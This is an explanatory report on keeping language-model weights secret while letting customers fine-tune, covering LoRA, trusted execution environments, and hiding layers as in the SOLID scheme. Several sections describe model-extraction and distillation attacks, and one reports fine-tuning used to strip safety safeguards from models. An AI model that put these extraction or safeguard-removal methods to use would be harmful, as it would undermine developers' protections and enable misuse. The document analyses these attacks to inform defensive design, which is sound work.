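# Protecting model weights while letting users fine-tune: what is lost and what can be kept

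## What is being protected, and what do users want to change?

A language model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine what the model does. There are often many billions of them, and the developer arrives at them by training the model. Training a leading model is very expensive but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, so most companies that sell access to their best models keep the weights secret. Many customers want to fine-tune these models, which means adapting them to their own work by training them further on their own data. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so keeping them secret limits what customers can retrain. If a provider hands the weights over, however, it can no longer stop anyone from copying them.

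A hospital might have ten years of discharge letters that it is not allowed to send outside its own network. It might want a model that drafts new letters in the house style and gets the local drug names right. A law firm with confidential client files is in much the same position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives legal drafting and medical note-taking as examples of what developers fine-tune models for.

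### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, from the bottom layers nearest the input to the top layers nearest the output. Each layer multiplies its input by its own matrices of weights, applies a few simpler operations, and passes the result to the layer above. After the top layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. This computation is called the forward pass.

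Training adds a backward pass through the layers. The training program first computes a loss, a number that is larger the less probability the model gave to the token that actually came next in the text. The backward pass then works from the top layer down to compute the gradient, which is, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Then the gradient for the weights in W is gxᵀ, and the gradient passed to the layer below is Wᵀg. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with more text.

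Computing Wᵀg requires W, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep the weights secret. Nobody can run the backward pass through a layer without its weights or help from someone who has them.

Full-parameter fine-tuning can change every weight. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the result as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, the original weights plus an update with as many numbers as the model itself. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, each customised version required a 350-gigabyte file. Training required about 1.2 terabytes of memory, since the usual algorithm also stores running averages for each weight it adjusts.

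Hu and colleagues suspected that the useful part of the update was far simpler than its size suggested. Their method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes each original matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, alongside it, so that the layer computes

h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the user picks. B starts out as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model. (Hu and colleagues also multiply BAx by a constant, which the example here sets to 1.)

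Let W₀ have the rows (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), and let the input x be (1, 2, 1). The frozen matrix alone gives W₀x = (3, 2, 4). Suppose training at rank 1 produces the row A = (1, 0, 1) and the column B = (0.5, 0, −1). Then Ax = 1 + 1 = 2, BAx = (1, 0, −2), and the layer's new output is (4, 2, 2). Training has changed the layer's behaviour without changing W₀. The user can also permanently merge BA into W₀. The merged matrix W₀ + BA has the rows (1.5, 0, 2.5), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0) and gives the same output.

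Here LoRA trained six numbers instead of the nine that full fine-tuning would have trained, which is a small saving. The saving grows with the size of the matrix, because LoRA trains r × (d + k) numbers and full fine-tuning trains d × k. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates this with a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8. For a square matrix of that width, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers and full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216, or 256 times as many. On GPT-3, with r = 4 and only some of the matrices adapted, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Quality held up in their tests. On RoBERTa base, a small language model, LoRA averaged 87.2 on a standard set of language tasks, against a published 86.4 for full fine-tuning. A later variant, QLoRA, saves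 more memory by applying LoRA to a compressed copy of the model.

LoRA reduces the number of parameters the hospital must train, but the hospital still needs the full model. Training uses the frozen weights in both the forward and backward passes, and the resulting 35-megabyte file is useless without the 350-gigabyte model it modifies.

### Three ways of supplying a model

The simplest option for the hospital is to download a model. Developers such as Meta and DeepSeek publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The hospital can then run any kind of fine-tuning on its own computers, without any letters leaving the building. The developer gains wide use and many outside testers, but permanently loses control of the weights. Bengio and colleagues point out that a hosting site can take a model down, but nobody can recall the copies already made, and the developer cannot make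 users install a fix. The hospital may also have to accept a weaker model. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

When the hospital fine-tunes through the provider's own service, it uploads its letters and the provider trains the model on its own machines. The hospital can then send requests to the customised model but never sees the weights. The provider can also inspect the training data, refuse a job or withdraw the customised model. Bengio and colleagues listed OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of a model offered on these terms, although OpenAI has since moved to end self-serve fine-tuning.

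This hospital cannot use the service because it is not allowed to send the letters outside. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* that strict regulations prohibit privacy-sensitive users, such as healthcare organisations, from uploading sensitive data to outside services. This is probably too sweeping as a general rule, because some institutions do process records in outside clouds under contract. But a contract with patients or clients, or a cautious internal policy, can rule out uploads just as a law can.

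The third arrangement is a closed model on the customer's own premises. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Google's model as the first proprietary frontier model offered this way, when OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet support it for their latest models. That changed in December 2026. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026), customers can now run Anthropic's Claude in their own data centres through AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that the offer also includes OpenAI's models. The customer supplies the space, power and cooling, and AWS builds and operates the equipment, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Claude on-premises*. Prompts to Claude and its answers stay on the customer's premises.

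So the hospital gets a first-rate model and keeps its records on site, and the provider does not have to publish anything. But it is not clear that the hospital can change the model, because Business Quarter describes inference, meaning running a finished model, and does not mention fine-tuning. The provider also takes on a new risk, because its weights now sit in a building that belongs to someone else. Huang and colleagues warn that an intruder can extract a model's weights directly from the processors and memory of a local installation.

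### Theft and harmful retraining

Providers have two quite different reasons to guard weights, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

One reason to protect model weights is to prevent theft or copying. The standard account is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, an American policy research organisation. RAND argues that weights are what a thief would most want, because they combine everything expensive about a model: the data, the computing power and the algorithmic tricks. It cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs little more than the computing power to run them, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

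RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to armed break-ins. It defined five levels of security to match five grades of attacker, and judged that no one could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states. One of its urgent recommendations was confidential computing, which keeps weights protected while a machine is using them. RAND was considering the AI companies' own systems. A model in the hospital's basement is harder to protect, because physical access to the machine is one of the 38 routes and the customer already has it.

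How often theft happens is less clear. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had irreversibly leaked, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. These findings are compatible if a leak doesn't count as theft, but the provider has lost its secret either way. A rival can also copy a model without reading its weights, by training a substitute on its outputs. RAND's list includes this method too, which is called a distillation attack.

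The other reason is to prevent harmful retraining. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning can undo that training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They add that enough fine-tuning on enough data can remove the safeguards from any model, so the practical aim is to make removing them burdensome. This harm comes from how someone modifies the weights, which may be freely available, and doesn't require theft.

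A scheme can protect a model against copying without protecting it against harmful retraining, or the reverse. Suppose a provider hides a few layers of its model and lets the hospital retrain the rest. If the hidden layers resist copying, the provider has protected its investment, but a malicious customer can still retrain the open layers for harmful ends. A developer might instead publish weights that run normally but resist fine-tuning, to whatever extent such methods work. That would hinder harmful retraining but not copying, since everyone already has the file. Even keeping all the weights secret doesn't rule out harmful retraining. Casper and colleagues note that several demonstrations of safeguard removal used providers' own fine-tuning services, where the attackers never saw the weights. RAND reasonably left misuse of legitimate interfaces out of its study.

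### Trusted execution environments

Ordinary encryption protects weights stored on disk or crossing a network, but not while they are in use on a customer's machine, because a computer has to decrypt data to work with it. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, makes this point about customers' prompts, which are unencrypted in memory while a model processes them. The model's weights are unencrypted in memory then too.

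A trusted execution environment (TEE) closes that gap in hardware. It is an isolated area of a machine that keeps the machine's owner and administrators from reading or altering its contents. Through a procedure called attestation, the hardware gives a remote party evidence of which software is running inside. A provider could therefore ship its weights encrypted, check the attestation, and release the key only to a genuine TEE running the approved program.

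Much of the commercial interest in isolation concerns the customer's secrets. Cohere's product, the subject of Kerner's article, keeps prompts away from Cohere. Amazon's new isolation hardware, Nitro v7, prevents both Amazon and the model's developer from accessing customer data. *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Amazon considers the hardware one reason Anthropic agreed to local installation. Protecting weights instead means keeping out the customer, who owns the building where the model runs. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* includes training material on using TEEs and attestation to protect both model weights and prompts.

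Huang and colleagues call the computational overhead of running a whole large model in a TEE prohibitive. Processor-based TEEs are slow for large models, but the isolation causes less of the slowness than they suggest. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Meta's Llama 2 models inside SGX and TDX, two TEEs built into Intel processors. On a single processor, SGX reduced speed by about 5 to 6 percent and TDX by about 6 to 11 percent, which a hospital could tolerate.

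The 70-billion-parameter version did not fit in the memory attached to one processor. When a model is spread over two processors, data must cross an encrypted link between them, and the TEE software places the data badly in memory. With two processors, the overhead of TDX rose to between 12 and 24 percent, and that of SGX to as much as 230 percent. The 70-billion-parameter model also took longer than the target of 200 milliseconds per token, which Chrapek and colleagues had based on human reading speed.

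The larger slowdown comes from using a general-purpose processor. Large models normally run on graphics processors, or GPUs, which do thousands of multiplications at once. *Evaluating the Performance of the DeepSeek Model in Confidential Computing Environment* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model generated about 25.7 tokens per second inside a TDX environment and over 202 on a GPU. A 14-billion-parameter model generated about 3.3 tokens per second on the processor, slower than most people read. *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design* (2025) reports a similar ratio, with GPUs about nine times as fast as TDX on small models.

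Newer GPUs have their own TEEs, which changes that calculation. Huang and colleagues took a different approach with SOLID, which puts only a few of the model's layers in a secure environment. The rest can run on ordinary GPUs, where the hospital can read and retrain them.

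## Why can securing weights make fine-tuning worse?

A layer inside a secure environment still runs in the forward pass, but the user can't read or change its weights. This can hurt fine-tuning even in layers the provider has left open, because a secured layer may block the gradients used to update them. Whether it blocks them depends on its position in the model.

### Gradients in a four-layer model

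Suppose a model has four layers, each of which multiplies its input by a single weight. From bottom to top, the weights are 2, 1, 3 and 0.5, so an input of 1 becomes 2, stays at 2, then becomes 6 and finally 3. If the correct output is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is ½ × (3 − 5)² = 2, and its gradient with respect to the output is 3 − 5 = −2.

The backward pass starts from that −2 and works down through the layers. With one weight per layer, the gradient formulas given earlier become ordinary multiplication. The weight's gradient is the layer's output gradient times its input, and the gradient passed to the layer below is the output gradient times the weight.

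| Layer | Weight | Input | Gradient at output | Gradient for weight | Gradient passed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (top) | 0.5 | 6 | −2 | −12 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −3 | −6 | −3 |
| 1 (bottom) | 2 | 1 | −3 | −3 | not needed |

Now suppose the provider hides layer 1 and freezes its weight at 2. The secure area receives the input 1 and outputs 2. The user runs the other three layers, computes the loss, and works backward through layers 4, 3 and 2, whose weights are on the user's machine. To train layer 2, the user needs the secure area's output but not its weight. The secure area therefore only runs forward, and the user can train every layer above it.

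Suppose the provider hides layer 4 instead. The user runs layers 1 to 3 and sends the resulting 6 into the secure area, which returns the output 3. From this the user can work out the loss and the −2. But the gradients for all three open layers depend on the −1 that comes from multiplying −2 by the hidden weight. The user can't train those layers by the usual method unless the secure area runs its own backward step and releases the result.

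Releasing gradients can also help a would-be thief work out the weights. Dividing −1 by −2 gives 0.5, the secret weight. (In a model this simple, the outputs also reveal it, since 3 divided by 6 is 0.5.) A real layer is far harder to solve for, because one layer of Llama2-7B, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, has about 200 million weights, but each released gradient still adds some information about them.

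The same reasoning applies to middle layers. If the provider hides layer 2, the user can train layers 3 and 4 freely but needs the secure area's help to train layer 1.

### What the user loses

Even when the hidden layer is at the bottom, the user can't update its weights. In the example, training would have raised the bottom weight, but it stays at 2. LoRA doesn't solve this, because its added matrices would also have to be inside the hidden layer.

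The open layers can sometimes make up for a frozen one. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) derive a condition for this in *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They approximate the loss near the starting point by a quadratic function, then freeze one layer and train the others to their best values. Let u be the size of the frozen layer's own gradient, scaled by the curvature of the loss, and C a limit on how much the other layers can offset. If u is larger than C, freezing the layer raises the final loss by at least ½(u − C)². If u is smaller than C, the formula gives no minimum increase. The result describes fully trained models, so in a short or conservative training run the other layers might not compensate as much as it allows.

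Securing weights can also make fine-tuning worse by keeping gradients from the user, an effect that experiments easily miss. Huang and colleagues found that Llama2-70B could be customised about equally well whether its top two or bottom two layers were hidden. But they ran their customisation experiments with standard training software on ordinary GPUs, where gradients can presumably pass through a "hidden" layer like any other. If so, their scores reflect the effect of freezing weights but not of withholding gradients.

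Training may also be slower, since every batch of text must pass through the secure area. Huang and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter models on batches of 128 examples of up to 512 tokens. Llama2-7B passes 4,096 numbers per token from one layer to the next. At two bytes per number, a hidden bottom layer would send out up to about 540 megabytes per training step. A hidden top layer would receive that much and send back the same amount in gradients.

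If the bottom layer is frozen, the user can avoid some of this traffic. The layer's output for a given text never changes, so the user could save it on the first pass and reuse it. The saved outputs for the 262,000 maths examples that Huang and colleagues used would fill about 1.1 terabytes if every example were full length.

Freezing the bottom layers also saves computation, because the backward pass can stop early. *AutoFreeze* (2021) points out that this works only from the bottom up, so freezing layers 3 and 4 while layers 1 and 2 still train brings no speed-up. Xu and colleagues added the same number of LoRA matrices at different depths in GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model. Training the matrices near the output took 30 to 34 percent less time and used about 56 percent less peak memory than training those near the input. Neither study used secure hardware, and whether a user saves time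 overall depends on how slow the secure area is.

Users also lose the freedom to change the model's architecture or look inside it. They can't remove a hidden layer, compress it or merge a LoRA update into it, and some diagnostic methods stop working. In *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) locate the sensitive parts of a model by blanking out some of each layer's outputs and measuring how much the final answer changes. If the provider hides five layers and releases only the output of the fifth, nobody outside can run that test on the first four. A hospital trying to find out why its model confuses two drug names could search only the open part. Huang and colleagues measured customisation by improvements on benchmarks, which don't capture this kind of loss.

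### How the cost grows with the number of hidden layers

Huang and colleagues tested how much freezing layers harms fine-tuning. They used two models with 32 layers each, Llama2-7B and Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2. They hid progressively more layers, starting from the bottom, and fine-tuned the rest on a collection of maths problems. They then measured accuracy on GSM8K, a standard test of grade-school word problems.

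| Layers hidden in Llama2-7B | Accuracy (%) | Layers hidden in Phi-2 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.34 | None | 59.60 |
| 1 | 28.96 | 2 | 59.59 |
| 5 | 21.76 | 6 | 58.60 |
| 9 | 21.46 | 10 | 58.45 |
| 13 | 20.85 | 14 | 55.19 |
| 17 | 20.11 | 18 | 56.25 |
| 21 | 21.46 | 22 | 54.59 |
| 25 | 21.44 | 26 | 55.34 |
| 29 | 18.73 | 30 | 54.59 |
| All (no tuning) | 20.32 | All (no tuning) | 57.77 |

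These numbers are easier to compare as gain retained, which is the improvement from fine-tuning the protected model as a share of the improvement from fine-tuning the fully open one. Fine-tuning the open Llama2-7B raised its score by 9.02 points. With one layer hidden, the gain was 8.64 points, or 96 percent of that. With five hidden, it was 1.44 points, or 16 percent, even though 27 of the 32 layers were still open.

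GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the difference between hiding no layers and hiding one is five questions, which is well within chance. With five layers hidden, the model answered 95 fewer questions correctly than with one, a drop far too large to be due to chance in the test. Huang and colleagues did not report runs with two, three or four layers hidden, so the score may have dropped suddenly at one layer or fallen steadily over all four additional layers. A provider would need to know which to judge whether hiding a second or third layer would lower the score too much.

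Oddly, the score levelled off after the initial fall, and hiding five layers gave almost the same score as hiding 25. If each additional frozen layer removed some of the model's ability to learn, the score should have kept falling. Instead, the models seem to have learned almost nothing once five or more layers were hidden.

Phi-2 behaved differently. Its score held up with two layers hidden and fell by about a point with six or ten. In all five runs with 14 or more layers hidden, it scored below the untuned model's 57.77, so the customer would have done better not to fine-tune. Five results in the same direction are unlikely to be a fluke. With 22 or 30 layers hidden, the score was 54.59, or 42 fewer correct answers than without tuning. But fine-tuning the fully open model added only 24 correct answers, so percentages of Phi-2's gain mean very little.

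### What layer-freezing studies find

Researchers have frozen lower layers for years, usually to save time and memory, and have often found that quality drops only a little. Much of the early work used Google's 2018 language model BERT and its relatives. In *What Would Elsa Do?*, Lee, Tang and Lin (2019) froze BERT and RoBERTa from the bottom up and fine-tuned the remaining layers on standard language tasks, averaging five runs. They concluded that training only the top quarter of the layers achieved 90 percent of full quality on most tasks. With nine of the 12 layers of the smaller BERT frozen, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 84.2 to 82.0 percent. The main exception was a test of grammatical acceptability, where the score fell from 58.3 to 47.5.

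Results were similar for answering questions about a passage. In *Exploring BERT Parameter Efficiency on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset v2.0* (2020), freezing the bottom six of BERT's 12 layers lowered the score from 76.3 to 75.2 and cut training time from 255 to 218 minutes. Freezing nine layers lowered the score to 72.5, and freezing 11 lowered it to 65.9. *AutoFreeze* found that fixed freezing schemes, some of which trained only the last layer, lowered BERT's accuracy at classifying film reviews by 0.5 to 1.7 percent.

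Some of the contrast with Llama2-7B comes from the choice of measure. Lee and colleagues measured the share of the final score that was kept, which includes whatever the model could do before its layers were tuned. Phi-2 with 30 layers hidden does well on that measure, keeping 92 percent of the score (54.59 out of 59.60), even though fine-tuning had made it worse. The BERT results are also more uneven when measured by the share of the gain kept. Freezing nine layers kept 92 percent of the gain on the sentence task above but only about 48 percent on a smaller task of the same kind, if the gain is measured from a BERT with all its layers frozen and only the output stage trained. Llama2-7B with five layers hidden does badly on either measure, however, since it also kept only 74 percent of the final score.

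More recent results are mixed. *FARM* (2026) trained a 24-layer model to find matching components for automated workflows. With the lower 12 layers frozen, the model succeeded 85 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent after full fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues found the reverse when they continued training Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, on Chinese text. Freezing the lower half gave the worst score on a Chinese exam, 25.4 percent, compared with 26.6 percent for training everything and 29.4 percent for freezing the upper half. But guessing on a four-option exam would score about 25 percent, so these scores are weak evidence of how much any of these models learned.

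The most useful comparison is on the same maths test. *DiaBlo* (2025) proposes a fine-tuning method that trains small square blocks along the diagonal of each weight matrix. One of its experiments trained only eight neighbouring layers of the 32-layer Llama3-8B at a time and froze the rest:

| Layers trained in Llama3-8B | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1–8 (bottom) | 60.67 |
| 9–16 | 58.92 |
| 17–24 | 40.47 |
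| 25–32 (top) | 31.63 |

Training the top layers alone worked badly, which fits the low scores of Llama2-7B when most of its layers were hidden. But training only layers 9 to 16, with the bottom eight frozen, came within two points of training only the bottom eight. The method scored 67.68 when it trained blocks in every layer. So a provider could freeze this model's bottom eight layers, and users could still get most of the benefit of maths tuning.

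Xu and colleagues found much the same in Qwen3-8B when they added LoRA to only five layers. Training five layers near the input gave 75.8 percent on GSM8K, compared with 70.0 for five in the middle, 61.3 for five near the output and 70.4 for LoRA in every layer. A provider that hid the layers near the input would therefore keep users from training the most useful ones, though users restricted to the middle layers could still match ordinary LoRA. On Llama2-7B, the position of the five layers hardly mattered, with scores between 7.9 and 8.8 percent, far below the 20.2 percent from LoRA in every layer.

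These studies support the view of Huang and colleagues that training only the top layers of a model is a poor way to improve its maths. But they give no reason to expect that hiding just the bottom five layers would remove five-sixths of the gain.

### What could explain the difference?

One possible cause is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Huang and colleagues trained Llama2-7B using LoRA at rank 32 and a learning rate of 0.00002. *DiaBlo* used a rate ten times higher when it trained Llama2-7B on maths with its own method. A LoRA update starts from zero, so it may not grow much if the steps are small.

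The fully open model's score also suggests that the training was weak. Huang and colleagues got Llama2-7B to 29.34 percent on GSM8K. *DiaBlo* cites 60.6 percent for LoRA and 66.5 percent for full fine-tuning on the same model family. Those higher scores had an advantage, because the training data included problems adapted from GSM8K's training questions. But *DiaBlo* also cites 42.7 percent for QLoRA on a compressed Llama2-7B, trained on a much smaller dataset. The model could clearly have learned much more than it did in the experiment on hidden layers.

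Weak training could make hiding layers look more harmful than it is. A change in a low layer alters the input of every layer above it, so small updates near the bottom might account for much of a small overall gain. With larger training steps, the open layers might have learned to compensate, which is consistent with the analysis by Xu and colleagues. This is a guess, since nobody has published the five-layer run at a higher learning rate. Better training could also widen the gap, since the open model would gain more and the protected model might not keep up.

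The LoRA settings may matter in other ways. Huang and colleagues used LoRA for Llama2-7B and full-parameter fine-tuning for Phi-2, and Phi-2 declined less steeply. But Phi-2 is also a different model that was already good at maths, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the training method.

Maths may be an unusually harsh test. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) removed layers from Llama and Qwen models and found that maths depended heavily on a few layers, while recalling facts did not. In most of the BERT studies, the model had to choose between a few labels, which the upper layers can perhaps learn by themselves. *Not All LoRA Parameters Are Essential* (2025) suggests that lower layers take in the context and upper layers form the answer. Its indirect evidence is that, in a tuned Llama model, the probabilities of the answer's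 first few words stay low in the bottom layers and rise in higher layers.

*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) tested this more directly, in models that send their data through the same stack of layers several times. When LoRA acted at layer 20 during the last pass only, the model learned the format of the answers but got no further through a multi-step task, scoring 2.6 against 2.5 without LoRA. With LoRA at layer 6, it scored 21.6. Something similar might explain why Phi-2 got worse. If the top layers pick up the style of the new training data without the reasoning, the model could lose some of its old habits and gain nothing. Maths can't fully explain the result, because the *DiaBlo* result with eight frozen bottom layers was on the same test. But if maths is part of the problem, the hospital's discharge letters might suffer less from hidden layers than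 word problems do.

Chance in the training run is the least convincing explanation. Huang and colleagues used a single random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training, for the 7-billion-parameter models, so they could not measure how much scores vary from run to run. In *TopoTuner* (2026), which froze selected attention matrices rather than whole layers, repeated runs of the same method typically differed by less than a point. Chance would also have to have affected all seven Llama2-7B runs with five or more hidden layers, but neither of the two runs with one or none. A fault or setting shared by those seven runs would better explain the flat scores. Repeating the five-layer run with a few seeds and a tenfold higher learning rate would help distinguish these explanations, and would not take much compute on a model of this size.

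## Which layers can be hidden at the least cost to users?

SOLID hides a model's bottom layers, while earlier schemes hid the top layers. Huang and colleagues compared SOLID with two of those schemes, whose designers were working on rather different problems.

### Schemes that hide the top layers

*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) is designed to protect image-recognition models on phones and other small devices from membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The last layers leak the most about that data, so DarkneTZ runs them in the device's TEE and leaves the rest in ordinary memory. The test board had only 16 mebibytes of secure memory, too little to hide a whole large model. Hiding just the last layer made the attack no better than guessing and added about 3 percent to the processor time needed to run the model.

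The fastest arrangement that Mo and colleagues timed hid the final step, which turns the model's raw scores into probabilities, and the calculation of the loss. Hiding these can protect the people in the training data, but it keeps none of the model's weights secret because neither contains any.

Unlike SOLID, DarkneTZ lets users fine-tune the hidden layers too. During fine-tuning, the TEE computes the loss, runs the backward pass through its own layers, updates their weights and passes the gradients down to the open layers. Hiding as many layers as the secure memory could hold increased the processor time for training by about 10 percent. However, when Huang and colleagues adapted DarkneTZ as a baseline for language models, they hid the last layer and let users train only the others.

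*A Split-and-Privatize Framework for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the other scheme, SAP, in which the customer gets the bottom layers and the provider keeps the top layers on its servers. The customer runs its private text through the bottom layers, adds random noise to the results and sends them to the provider. The provider runs the top layers and returns the output. The customer has the correct answers, so it computes the loss and sends back the gradient at the output. The provider then runs the backward pass and trains LoRA matrices in the top layers.

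SAP is a split learning method. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents split learning mainly as a way for organisations with little computing power to fine-tune large models.

The number of layers an SAP customer receives can vary. Shen and colleagues used RoBERTa-Large, which has 24 layers, and gave the customer either between one and eight of them or only the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. They tested how much of the customer's text the provider could reconstruct from what it received. Without added noise, the provider could recover all of the text from the embedding layer's output, about 80 percent after two further layers, 41 percent after six and 23 percent after eight.

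Keeping the customer's layers frozen only slightly reduced accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive, from 95.89 percent with ordinary fine-tuning to 95.53 with six frozen layers and 95.21 with eight. Shen and colleagues recommended six layers, a quarter of the model, for customers with enough computing power. They chose that number mostly to protect the customer's text. Even with added noise, which lowered accuracy by about one point, the provider could still recover 38 percent of the text, which a hospital that isn't allowed to send its letters outside could hardly accept.

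Huang and colleagues turned this into a baseline called SAP-DP, which leaves the bottom six layers open however deep the model is. On Llama2-70B, that hides 74 of the 80 layers, or 92.5 percent. SAP-DP also adds noise to the model's outputs. The user can train only the six open layers, whereas in the original SAP the provider trains the hidden ones.

The change makes SAP look worse than it probably is. On Llama2-7B, SAP-DP's scores in maths, code, medicine, law and finance match the untuned model's to two decimal places. It would be very surprising if fine-tuning six layers changed none of these scores, so the baseline may not have trained properly. Either way, we can infer little from SOLID's lead over SAP-DP about how SOLID would compare with SAP as Shen and colleagues designed it.

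### Moving the hidden layers to the bottom

*Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-Box Extractions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper from the same group as SOLID, first proposed hiding a small number of layers near the input, in a scheme called EX-Priv. On Llama2-7B, hiding one layer gave about as much resistance to copying as hiding all 32.

In a later preprint, *Archilles’ Heel in Semi-open LLMs*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) called the method SCARA. They tested it on five models with 1.3 billion to 70 billion parameters. They also described a score for choosing how many layers to hide without attacking each version of the model. They presented the work under the name SOLID at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in November 2025.

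SOLID keeps SCARA's method but runs the hidden layers in a TEE on the customer's premises, whereas SCARA's users reach them through an online service. The bottom layers take the text as input, so if they ran on the provider's servers, the hospital would have to send every letter to the provider.

### How SOLID decides how many layers to hide

SOLID starts from a distillation attack in which a thief sends the model many questions and records its answers. The thief then keeps the open layers, replaces the secret ones with layers of random weights, and trains the resulting model on the recorded answers. The distillation ratio is this copy's score on a set of tests divided by the original's, so a lower ratio means better protection.

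A provider that hides everything gives the thief no layers to start from. SOLID aims to find the smallest hidden set that protects the model almost as well. If R(I) is the distillation ratio when the provider hides the set of layers I, the condition is

R(I) ≤ (1 + ε) × R(all layers)

where ε is a tolerance that Huang and colleagues set to 0.05. In other words, seeing the open layers should raise the thief's ratio by no more than 5 percent.

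The direct way to check this is to attack the model with each candidate set of layers hidden, which takes a lot of computing. For all but the largest model, each attack involved five passes through 51,000 examples, and Huang and colleagues repeated it with three random seeds. SOLID instead uses distillation difficulty, which is the model's average loss when random layers replace the hidden ones and the thief has not yet done any training. A high loss means the thief starts with a model that performs badly.

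Huang and colleagues estimated the score from about 1,500 examples and three random starts. That takes around 4,500 forward passes for each candidate set, compared with 765,000 training passes for the attacks. The procedure is then simple:

1. Compute the score with every layer hidden, and take 95 percent of it as the threshold.
2. Hide the bottom layer and compute the score.
3. If the score is below the threshold, hide the next layer up and try again. Stop at the first set that reaches it.

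For Llama2-7B, the score with everything hidden is 11.19, so the threshold is 0.95 × 11.19 = 10.63. Huang and colleagues also scored some sets smaller than a full layer. These sets contain only the matrices used in attention, the part of a layer that passes information between tokens.

| Hidden part of Llama2-7B | Share of weights | Score | Reaches 10.63? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention matrix | 0.25% | 1.96 | No |
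| Two attention matrices | 0.5% | 1.93 | No |
| All four attention matrices in a layer | 1% | 8.66 | No |
| Bottom layer | 3% | 10.87 | Yes |
| Bottom two layers | 7% | 11.75 | Yes |
| Bottom five layers | 15% | 11.48 | Yes |
| Bottom 16 layers | 50% | 11.57 | Yes |
| Everything | 100% | 11.19 | – |

SOLID therefore hides one layer. Hiding 160 million weights, about four-fifths of a layer, still fell short at 9.25.

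With a random bottom layer and its other 31 layers intact, Llama2-7B has a loss of 10.87, which is worse than uniform guessing. A model that gave all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 10.37, the natural logarithm of 32,000.

Once the loss is this high, hiding more layers hardly changes it, and the score for two hidden layers is higher than the score for all of them. The estimates also vary a little. Another table in the paper gives 11.11 instead of 10.87 for the same bottom layer. The difference of 0.24 equals the margin by which 10.87 passed, but both figures lead to the same choice.

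For Mistral-7B, a similar model, the rule may hide more than it needs to. Hiding 100 million weights, roughly half a layer, scored 11.14, above the threshold of 10.64. SOLID adds whole layers, so it hides the other half too. Users therefore lose an extra half layer of trainable weights, a small part of the model's 32 layers.

### How reliable is the score?

Huang and colleagues justify the score by approximating the loss after the attack as the loss before it plus a term that depends on how far training moves the weights. They argue that this term is small in large networks, citing results about much simpler, single-layer networks. If so, the loss before training would be a good guide to the loss afterwards.

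The theoretical argument for the score is weak because it assumes that training barely changes the loss. If that were true, distillation attacks would never work, and some clearly do. When Huang and colleagues hid only the 27th of Mistral-7B's 32 layers, the score before training was 10.34, about as bad as giving every token the same probability. After training, the copy reached about half of the original's performance.

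The experimental evidence is stronger. In each of four models, Huang and colleagues compared the scores of different sets of hidden layers with the distillation ratios the attacks achieved. The correlations were between −0.92 and −0.98, so higher scores went with worse copies. Part of this correlation comes from easy cases, however, because almost any measure would separate a model with a random bottom layer from one with a random layer near the top. SOLID has to make finer distinctions near the top of the scale. Hiding the 27th layer of Mistral-7B gave a score that was 92 percent of the fully hidden value, three percentage points below the threshold, but protected the model poorly.

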